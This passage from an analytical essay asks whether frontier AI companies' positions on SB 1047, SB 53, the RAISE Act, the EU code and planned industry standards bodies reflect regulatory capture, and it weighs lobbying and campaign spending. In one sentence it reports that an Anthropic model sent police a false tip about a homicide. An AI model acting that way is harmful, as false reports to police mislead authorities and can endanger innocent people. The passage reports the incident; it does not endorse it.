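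Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters. In its announcement of 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Congress acted. KQED described it as the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure in order to compete. Senator Scott Wiener's office also presented the bill as creating a level playing field by turning voluntary commitments into law.

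A company can call for a level playing field as a way to raise its rivals' costs. But Anthropic also praised the bill's exemptions for smaller companies, so the rivals it wanted to bind were mostly other large ones. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish a compliance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

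In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they followed Europe's code or worked with federal safety testers, but it did not mention SB 53 by name. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonising state and federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step.

The trade groups objected more openly. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made changes. These three wanted better protection for trade secrets and 60 days to correct a violation, and they thought a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error.

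These three groups also objected to the exemption for companies with sales below $500 million. They argued that small developers could build dangerous models too, gave DeepSeek as an example, and asked for a law based on the risk of the model instead of the size of the company. Without the exemption, the heavier duties would have cost an independent developer with sales of $200 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations about 0.6 per cent of its revenue, on the cost estimate used earlier.

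Here, organisations representing large companies asked for a change that would have burdened entrants, as the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts. The governor's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, so the organisations had not made up the safety argument for this bill. The request may also have been a tactic, since a bill that covered startups would have had more opponents. The legislature kept the exemption.

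New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised it that month as too broad and a risk to smaller companies, though Anthropic took no formal position. In December the governor agreed with legislators to bring the law closer to SB 53 and cut those penalties by 90%. OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke in favour of it, while repeating that they wanted a federal law.

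### Who signed the European code

The EU's Code of Practice has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

Mistral and OpenAI announced within days that they would sign the code, and Anthropic followed on 21 July. Google agreed on 30 July but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The Commission's first list of signatories, at the start of August, also included Amazon and Microsoft but no Chinese developers.

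Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, an entrant, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is meant for severe risks, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The parts it rejected have little to do with severe risks, which implies that the safety duties were not its main obstacle.

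A signature is weak evidence that a company likes a rule, because the Act was already law and signing was meant to make compliance easier. Mistral signed about a week after its chief executive asked for a pause. A company may want a law delayed and still choose the easiest way to comply if it isn't delayed.

In 2023, the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued against binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy briefly proposed self-regulation instead. In May of that year, days after his Senate testimony, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the remark.

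### Overriding state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to support federal rules that would override state laws on frontier AI. Two months later the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed the Senate to agree. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban, saying ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and proposed a national transparency standard. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

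President Trump revived the idea in December 2025, when he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 was due to take effect three weeks later.

Most of the large developers tried to get rid of state AI laws. They would have had a reason to defend those laws if they had thought the laws protected them from entrants. A ban on state laws with no federal law in their place would have lifted the burden from entrants too.

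### The positions side by side

A dash means the company took no prominent public position of its own, though it may have belonged to a trade group that did.

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | EU Code (2025) | Federal override (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed by letter, 21 August | Asked governor to accept other rules instead, August; welcomed the law once signed | Spoke in favour, December | Signed in full | Asked for it, March |
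| Anthropic | "Support if amended", 23 July; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, 21 August | Endorsed, 8 September | Criticism from a co-founder, June; spoke in favour, December | Signed in full | Opposed ten-year ban, June |
| Google | Opposed by letter | – | – | Signed in full, with reservations | Asked for it, March |
| Meta | Opposed by letter, June | Called it a positive step once signed | – | Refused, 18 July | Reportedly lobbied for ten-year ban |
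| Microsoft | Opposed by letter | – | – | Signed in full | Reportedly lobbied for ten-year ban |
| Amazon | – | – | – | Signed in full | Reportedly lobbied for ten-year ban |
| xAI | Musk in favour, 26 August | – | – | Signed safety chapter only | – |
| Mistral | – | – | – | Signed in full; chief executive also asked for a pause of the AI Act, July | – |

### Why oppose a rule that would protect you?

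A rough calculation shows why the opposition to SB 1047 is hard to square with the simple capture story. Let *G* be the yearly profit an incumbent would lose if a new rival arrived, *p* the amount by which a rule lowers the chance of that happening, and *C* the rule's yearly cost to the incumbent. The incumbent gains if:

*p* × *G* > *C*

Suppose *G* is $1 billion. If *C* is $1.11 million, the earlier estimate for SB 53, the rule only has to lower the chance of a new rival by about 0.1 percentage points to be worth having. If SB 1047's audits and liability raised *C* to $50 million, it would have to lower the chance by 5 points. OpenAI, Google and Meta therefore either expected the bill to give them very little protection or thought it would cost them far more than the usual estimates of paperwork. In either case, protection from rivals was not their main concern. (They may also have feared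 that one state law would lead to others, which would make the true *C* larger still.)

Critics can reply that companies oppose rules that are expensive to follow and favour cheap ones. The record supports this, because resistance weakened as legislators removed audits, lowered penalties and let companies decide what to put in their safety plans. But cheap rules are also the least likely to deter entrants. Critics would still have to explain how a rule mild enough for OpenAI to welcome could keep out a company able to afford a frontier training run.

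Incumbents may also have opposed state laws because they hoped to shape a federal one. OpenAI's 2024 letter and the requests for federal override fit this explanation. But developers could also want a single national law for innocent reasons, such as having to write only one set of documents. The federal measures that OpenAI endorsed in 2024 would have placed no duties on frontier developers, so they could not have burdened its rivals. If this was capture, it was the kind that Wei and colleagues' experts feared most, which ends in weak rules or none.

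Trade groups also make developers' positions harder to determine, because a company can stay silent or sound constructive while an association it funds argues against a bill. The committee's list of opponents of SB 53 includes no frontier developer, but that doesn't mean none objected. We can't attribute an association's view to each of its members either, since members often disagree and the letters don't show who asked for what.

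Defenders of the capture theory can make it fit any position a company takes. They can read support for a rule as an attempt to burden rivals, opposition as an attempt to get a better rule, and silence as a sign that a trade group is lobbying on the company's behalf. The changes companies requested are a better test than whether they supported a bill, because a company that wants protection should ask for changes that hurt its rivals more than itself.

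Most of these requests fail that test. Longer reporting deadlines, smaller fines and fewer audits would help every developer, including small ones. The clearest exceptions are the requests to remove SB 1047's pricing rule and to end SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. Only the first succeeded, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Differences in what the companies sell, such as Meta's reliance on open weights, may explain more of the split than a shared wish to keep newcomers out.

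## Do business models predict developers' positions?

Business models predict some positions well, but not the ones that matter most to the entrenchment claim. Startup investors fought SB 1047, as one would expect, and Meta resisted a bill that was hard to reconcile with publishing its models. But OpenAI and Anthropic differed over SB 1047 even though they sell almost the same product. Two years later, people linked to the two companies funded opposite sides of a New York election.

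### Five predictions

Anyone who writes these predictions in 2026 already knows most of the answers, so they should follow only from how each company earns its money:

- A seller of closed models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can monitor its customers, block them or withdraw a model. It should accept duties that it can meet through this kind of control.
- A developer that publishes weights can't recall a copy or see what people do with it. It should resist duties that assume control after release.
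- A chip maker such as Nvidia should resist anything that makes customers buy fewer chips, and care little about paperwork.
- Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from advertising, cloud computing, software or shopping. They should oppose rules that reach into those platforms and worry less about rules that concern only models.
- An investor in many small firms should oppose fixed costs. If a rule costs every developer $100,000, the startups in a fund of 100 pay $10 million between them, while one large company pays $100,000.

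The table scores these predictions. Apart from the export controls, none of the rules was in force when the companies took their positions.

| Business model | Hits | Misses | Ambiguous or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Anthropic on SB 53; OpenAI and Anthropic on the EU code | OpenAI on SB 1047 | Anthropic on SB 1047, which it first wanted to weaken; OpenAI on SB 53, which it welcomed only after the governor signed it |
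| Published weights | Meta on SB 1047 | Mistral, which signed the EU code | Meta on the EU code, which it refused for broader reasons |
| Chips | Nvidia on export controls | None | Nvidia on SB 1047, where it took no prominent position |
| Cloud and advertising | Google and Microsoft on SB 1047, which required identity checks on large cloud customers | None | Microsoft and Google on licensing in 2023 |
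| Many small investments | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and the NVCA on SB 1047 | None | None |

The prediction about platforms is too loose to fail. Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023 and Google argued against it, and one could say that either was protecting its cloud business. The chip prediction has hardly faced a test, because the safety rules so far do not limit how many chips anyone buys. (Nvidia, like Meta, opposed a proposed federal body for AI in 2026, which its sales alone would not have predicted.)

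A good theory should also predict positions better than the crude theory that everyone opposes a rule that might cost them money. This comparison uses nine organisations with a known position on SB 1047: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (through Musk) and the three investor groups in the table. The crude theory is right about seven of them and wrong about Anthropic and xAI.

The business-model theory correctly predicts the positions of Meta and the three investor groups, as well as Anthropic and xAI if we score it generously. It is wrong about OpenAI. It is right about Google and Microsoft if we class them as cloud companies and wrong if we class them as sellers of closed models, so it makes either eight or six correct predictions. The investor groups overlap, so counting them separately makes both theories look more accurate than they are.

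### Same product, different positions

Differences in customers could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions, but not why Google and Microsoft took theirs. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may prefer a supplier that has to follow safety rules. Google and Microsoft also sell AI to businesses, yet both opposed SB 1047.

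Developers' existing safety practices are a worse predictor of their positions. A company that already does most of what a bill requires should have less reason to oppose it. When the legislature voted on SB 1047, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety protocols, and Meta and xAI had not. This correctly predicts the positions of Anthropic and Meta, but not those of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

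The founders' beliefs explain Anthropic's position better than its business model does. Its founders Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in early 2021 over disagreements about safety (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Anthropic had nothing to sell at the time, so their concern about safety can't have begun as an excuse for the business. It may have become profitable since, because a reputation for caution helps Anthropic win customers and recruit researchers.

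Musk's case is harder to interpret. He had called for AI regulation for years, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the largest models. He founded xAI the same month. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, and three weeks later he backed SB 1047, which would have covered both OpenAI and xAI. Conviction and rivalry would both have led him to support the bill, so we can't tell from his support which mattered more. xAI's business model might have predicted either position, since the company had published the weights of its first model but kept its newest one closed.

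Relations with the government also fail to explain Musk's position. He had endorsed Donald Trump the month before, and Trump's party was promising to repeal the federal order on AI. This explanation fits OpenAI better after the 2024 election than before it. OpenAI's request for federal rules that would override state laws suited the new administration, but it had written against SB 1047 while Joe Biden was president.

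Staff opinion also differed from company positions. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* counts donations from AI companies' employees to Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. By early June, Anthropic's staff had made 56 contributions worth $186,000, Google's 30 worth $73,800, OpenAI's 21 worth $57,500 and Meta's seven worth $16,250. Google and Meta have many times more employees than Anthropic, so support for Bores was probably much more common at Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's staff gave to Bores, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, funded a group that was trying to defeat him.

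A researcher could score OpenAI as a supporter or an opponent of the amended RAISE Act, depending on whether the company's statements or Brockman's donations count as its position. The company spoke in favour of the amended act in December 2025. Brockman gave his own money to a group that says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

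### When a stance changes and the product does not

OpenAI asked for a federal licence in May 2023, opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, asked for federal law to override state AI laws in March 2025 and accepted a milder New York law in December 2025. It sold access to closed models throughout. It also released open-weight models in August 2025, but kept its best models closed.

OpenAI's market position did change. GPT-4 was the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023, so a licensing requirement then could have protected something close to a monopoly. By August 2024 Anthropic, Google and Meta were all close behind. Keeping out a fifth developer would have been worth less to OpenAI, because it already shared the market with three others. On this account, self-interest explains both of OpenAI's positions.

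Several prominent safety researchers, including Jan Leike, also left OpenAI in the months before it wrote against SB 1047, which may have weakened support for regulation inside the company. And Altman could have sincerely wanted a federal licence but not a state law with uncapped damages. The public record doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

Anthropic moved the other way. In July 2024 it wanted California to intervene before harm occurred only in narrow circumstances. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic (2026) called transparency alone insufficient and asked for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These demands are closer to the licence Altman proposed than to anything in SB 53. Anthropic cited the speed of progress. Its Mythos model had found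 thousands of serious software vulnerabilities earlier that year.

Anthropic was also earning more than OpenAI by then. So in both 2023 and 2026, the leading seller of AI models asked for the government to have the power to stop other companies' models as well as its own. This pattern is consistent with the suspicion that both companies were seeking protection, but it rests on only two cases, and Anthropic was already friendlier to regulation than OpenAI in 2024, when it was much smaller.

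In the same statement, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation. These requests fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything Anthropic has said about safety laws, because they would hurt Chinese developers trying to catch up and cost Anthropic very little. Lower Chinese demand could even reduce the price Anthropic pays for chips. Anthropic says it wants to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian governments, and it may well be sincere even if it also benefits.

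### Did Meta's stance follow its release policy?

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid online service (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2026). If open weights were the main reason Meta opposed safety rules, its opposition should have softened after that release.

Meta's position had softened earlier, when it called SB 53 a positive step in autumn 2025. In July of that year, Mark Zuckerberg had written that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, so the company may already have been planning the change. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 did not make developers responsible for copies they no longer controlled, as SB 1047 might have.

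There is little sign that Meta softened further in 2026. It opposed the proposed federal body, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. That sum is weak evidence of Meta's position on frontier rules, because the company also lobbies on many other subjects, such as children's safety and advertising. Still, Meta's release policy alone seems a poor predictor of its political positions.

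Release policy may not be a fixed feature of a business at all. Xu and colleagues model an incumbent that sets a fee and decides how open to make its model, knowing that a rival will arrive later. Openness helps a customer build on the incumbent's model, but whatever the incumbent makes public also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The customer's own experience with the incumbent's model favours staying. The best choice depends on how strong that effect is:

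- If it is weak, keeping the customer isn't worth the cost. The incumbent publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can.
- At a middling level, the incumbent can keep the customer by becoming less open, so it does that and keeps the fee high.
- If it is strong, the incumbent charges a low fee to get the customer started and can afford to be more open again, though not completely.

Xu and colleagues' model has an implication for lobbying, although they do not study it. A rule requiring full openness would not affect the first kind of incumbent, which already publishes everything, but would take away a tool that the other two use to keep customers. One company could therefore favour such a rule and later oppose it as its customers became less likely to switch. Competition would then have changed both the company's product and its political position, without either change causing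 the other.

### Lobbying

Federal filings show how much companies spend on lobbying, but only roughly which issues they spend it on. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that in 2025 Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Nvidia spent seven times as much as it had in 2024, as federal policymakers debated chip exports.

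Anthropic and OpenAI spend less, but their totals are rising. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, which Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) called a record for both. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026), while Nvidia spent $1.25 million (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, puts the three companies' combined spending at about $7.5 million in the third quarter. POGO seems to count more spending than the other sources do, because its report implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, while the other sources' figures add up to $4.4 million.

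Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in lobbying spending mostly reflects its size. Each company spent slightly less than 0.02 per cent of its second-quarter revenue on lobbying. Anthropic lobbied on topics including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), so only part of the money concerned safety rules. Even so, it spent more on lobbying in three months than $1.11 million, the highest estimate of what SB 53 would cost a developer in its first year, so the paperwork can hardly be what these companies care about most.

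### The New York primary

Campaign money shows the split more clearly because each dollar supports or opposes a named candidate. Most of it comes from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and that Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

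Leading the Future and Public First spent against each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was a candidate. SB 53 had applied for almost six months by then, but the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, each filed a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The table lists the running totals from these filings alongside later press counts, which cover different sets of groups.

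| Count | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Filings of 10 June | $6.5 million (Think Big) | $3.9 million (Jobs and Democracy PAC alone) |
| Brown and colleagues, 17 June | $7.6 million | More than $10 million from groups that Anthropic partly funds |
| Rogelberg, 26 June | $8 million | $19 million from all pro-safety groups |
| Stan, November | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million from Public First |

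Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. To defeat Bores, an author of the RAISE Act, Leading the Future had spent about seven times the highest estimate of one developer's first-year compliance cost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to show other politicians what happens to those who regulate AI without the industry's input. If he is right, the donors were more worried about future laws than about the RAISE Act.

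Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, on condition that nobody uses it to influence an election. The many reports that describe the money for Bores as Anthropic's are therefore not quite accurate. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed the condition only after reporters asked about a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million of his own money.

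Anthropic's gift could still have helped campaigns indirectly. A nonprofit of this type can generally spend a little under half its budget on elections, so spending $40 million on public education would let it spend nearly $40 million more on campaigns, if other donors paid for them. Outsiders can't fully trace who paid. By July, Public First's three super PACs had spent $20.8 million but disclosed only $9.2 million in receipts, according to figures Citation Needed compiled from official filings.

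Neither network achieved much with its spending. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meta funded a separate effort and had set aside $65 million to help elect state officials friendly to AI.

Allies of two incumbents spent more than $20 million against each other over one of the safety laws' authors. We would not expect this if such laws reliably protected incumbents. At least one side must expect something else from these laws, or care about something other than protection.

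### What companies tell regulators

A systematic study of companies' policy submissions could test the business-model theory on far more cases. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, then sorted the commenters into six types, such as businesses, universities and trade groups.

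Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, and significantly less research and law than universities, governments and civil society groups. This counts against one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can supply. Of the 17 experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, nine named information management as a channel of industry influence and 13 named advocacy. However, companies also provide information outside public comments, such as in private meetings, which leave no citations to count.

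Tran and colleagues measured what commenters cited, not what they asked for, and grouped all businesses together. Their results therefore can't show whether Meta's requests differed from OpenAI's in the way the companies' products would predict, though researchers could code the same comments to find out. Even a close match between a company's requests and the final rule would not prove influence, because officials may have reached the same view on their own. Tran and colleagues also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

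### From a position to a gain

A company may support a rule because it expects an advantage over its rivals, because it is sincerely worried, or because it wants to avoid something stricter. Even a small chance of avoiding a stricter rule can justify support. Suppose a mild law would cost a company $1.11 million a year and a strict one $50 million. Supporting the mild law pays if it lowers the chance of the strict one by more than 1.11/50, or about 2.2 percentage points, even if the mild law hurts no rivals.

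All three motives lead to support, so support alone hardly helps to distinguish them, and the details are more useful. A company that wanted to burden entrants would oppose exemptions for small developers, but Anthropic praised the ones in SB 53. Anthropic has since also asked for the government to have the power to block its own models, which a company that only wanted to head off strict laws would not do. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act after the governor had agreed to weaken it, which looks more like an attempt to avoid strict laws. Sincere concern fits Anthropic's record on safety laws best, though its requests on chips and distillation could just as well reflect an expected advantage.

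Opposition is also hard to interpret. Meta may have opposed SB 1047 because it expected to become less competitive with closed developers, or because it thought the bill was badly written, and it would have written much the same letter in either case.

Even proof that a company expected a law to give it an advantage would not show that it gained one. If there were a 40 per cent chance that a company backed a law to hurt its rivals, and half of such hopes came true, the chance that it had this motive and gained the advantage would be only 20 per cent. Both numbers are invented, and half may be too high. Leading the Future's donors, for example, presumably expected more from their money than they got.

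## Could a standards body run by the largest developers shut out rivals?

A standards body run by the largest developers could shut out rivals even if its rules cost almost nothing to follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body but had not announced a launch by early December 2026. The White House's voluntary agreement with six AI companies is two months old, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December. Both are too new to have produced outcomes, so for now the evidence comes from their design and from what similar bodies have done in other industries.

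### How a safety standard can exclude a rival

Competitors that control a safety standard can keep out even a company that can afford to comply, by deciding that its product is unsafe, testing it late or refusing to recognise its auditor. Whoever runs the standards body decides which models need testing, what the tests are and who may carry them out.

None of this matters much unless somebody acts on the result. A developer that fails a private test can still sell its model, unless customers, insurers, cloud companies or governments insist on a pass. Suppose an entrant has yearly sales of $500 million, 40 per cent of those sales go to customers who will buy only certified models, and certification takes the entrant six months longer than it takes the incumbents. The entrant loses:

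0.4 × $500 million × 0.5 = $100 million

That is about 90 times the earlier $1.11 million estimate for the first year of complying with SB 53. If such customers account for only 1 per cent of sales, the loss is $2.5 million. These inputs are all invented, but they show that the harm depends mostly on how many buyers care about the certificate.

A standard can also exclude a whole type of product. For example, a requirement that every developer be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release would exclude anyone who publishes weights. The requirement might still be justified, because some models may be too dangerous to release without a way to recall them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the members had adopted it for safety, to get rid of cheap competitors, or for both reasons.

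### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under federal supervision, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The new body would test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of its money because it would need top experts and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

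Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They provisionally call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nearly everything known about the plan comes from The Information's unnamed sources, and the companies may have changed the plan since.

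The fullest summary of that report is 李's Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how developers should keep their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it would also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules.

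Membership was also undecided. The Authority itself would set the criteria for which models need assessment. According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some in the industry feared that open-weight developers would have little say in writing those standards.

Being left out of the first round would save Meta and the open-weight developers some work at first. It would put them at a disadvantage later if customers began treating certification as proof of safety, or if the founders settled the tests before others could join. Leaving out every open-weight model would be hard to defend on safety grounds, because Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index in October.

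Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for one, but Stan reports that it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both accounts could be right. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

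If these reports are accurate, Meta and Nvidia helped remove the supervisor that could have overruled an unfair decision against a rival. They may still prefer the result, because a private body with no legal powers can't stop Meta from releasing a model. The result also leaves three incumbents writing standards without the fourth, so this isn't simply a case of incumbents against entrants.

The planners have considered some leaders from outside the three companies. 金融界 reported that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, about becoming chief executive. He was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that attacked SB 1047 for favouring big companies. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was a possible scientific adviser. If she helped certify auditors, someone else would have to assess METR. 李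 cautions that the planners had not yet contacted everyone on their list.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, on 29 September with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards during training and use, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

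The Accord created no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Europe's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 already applied, but neither requires a developer to sign the Accord or join the Authority.

On 3 December the White House added deadlines, but none for finishing an audit. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

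The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards". If each company writes standards only for itself, it can't use them to exclude anyone. The danger would come later, if the six agreed on common standards at their regular meetings and customers or officials started applying them to other developers.

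The choice of auditors could cause trouble sooner. Desai (2026), whose company sells such audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independence. She also warns against making audits too expensive for smaller firms. Availability could matter as much as price. Six very rich companies have to hire auditors by the same date, so if few auditors have the expertise, an entrant that needs one next year may have to wait. The entrant may also hesitate to show an unreleased model to a firm that earns most of its income from OpenAI or Google.

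Access to officials is another possible advantage. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the government's AI task force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. That would be convenient for the task force, but the group's members could learn what the government expects before other developers do.

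*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Accord mentions the possibility of later laws. If the government turned the signatories' standards into law, developers that had no part in writing them would have to obey them.

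The distinction between voluntary and compulsory is already unclear. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent police a false tip about a homicide, the task force said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed self-regulation.

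### Agreements to slow down

On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. Amodei also wanted AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so they could check whether the companies kept their promises, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

If the leaders alone slowed down, their rivals would start to catch up. If the leaders made no progress for 60 days and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would go from 93 days behind them to about a month behind. So the leaders have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want an agreement that binds everyone.

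An agreement that bound everyone could preserve the leaders' position. Under a common limit on capability, followers could catch up with the leaders but not overtake them, and the leaders would keep their existing customers. A limit that applied only to new models would be worse for followers, because incumbents could go on selling models that nobody else was allowed to match.

Competitors who agree to limit what they develop may also break American antitrust law, and the largest AI companies have asked for an exemption so they can cooperate on safety. Courts have been reluctant to accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that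 competition itself was harmful.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Under current law, a rival excluded by a biased standard can sue for three times its losses. A broad exemption could take away that remedy, though it would not exclude anyone by itself.

The table lists where each arrangement could exclude a rival, along with some related proposals.

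| Arrangement | Latest known status | Where it could exclude a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 | Defining frontier models, choosing tests, certifying auditors |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Meetings on common standards; access to auditors |
| Antitrust exemption | Companies have asked for it | In court, after a standard has shut the rival out |
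| Agreement to slow development | Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 | Setting a limit that spares existing models |
| FRONTIER Act | House proposal with OpenAI's support | Deciding which outside evaluators qualify |
| Developers testing each other's models | Musk proposed it in September 2026 | Letting competitors see a model early and criticise it |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Politico reported on it in October 2026 | Official tests and the power to block a release, if the draft follows Anthropic's July proposals |

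The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to involve outside evaluators in development. Musk wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to test each other's models. His plan would let at least some entrants take part, but every tester would have a reason to find fault with a competitor's model.

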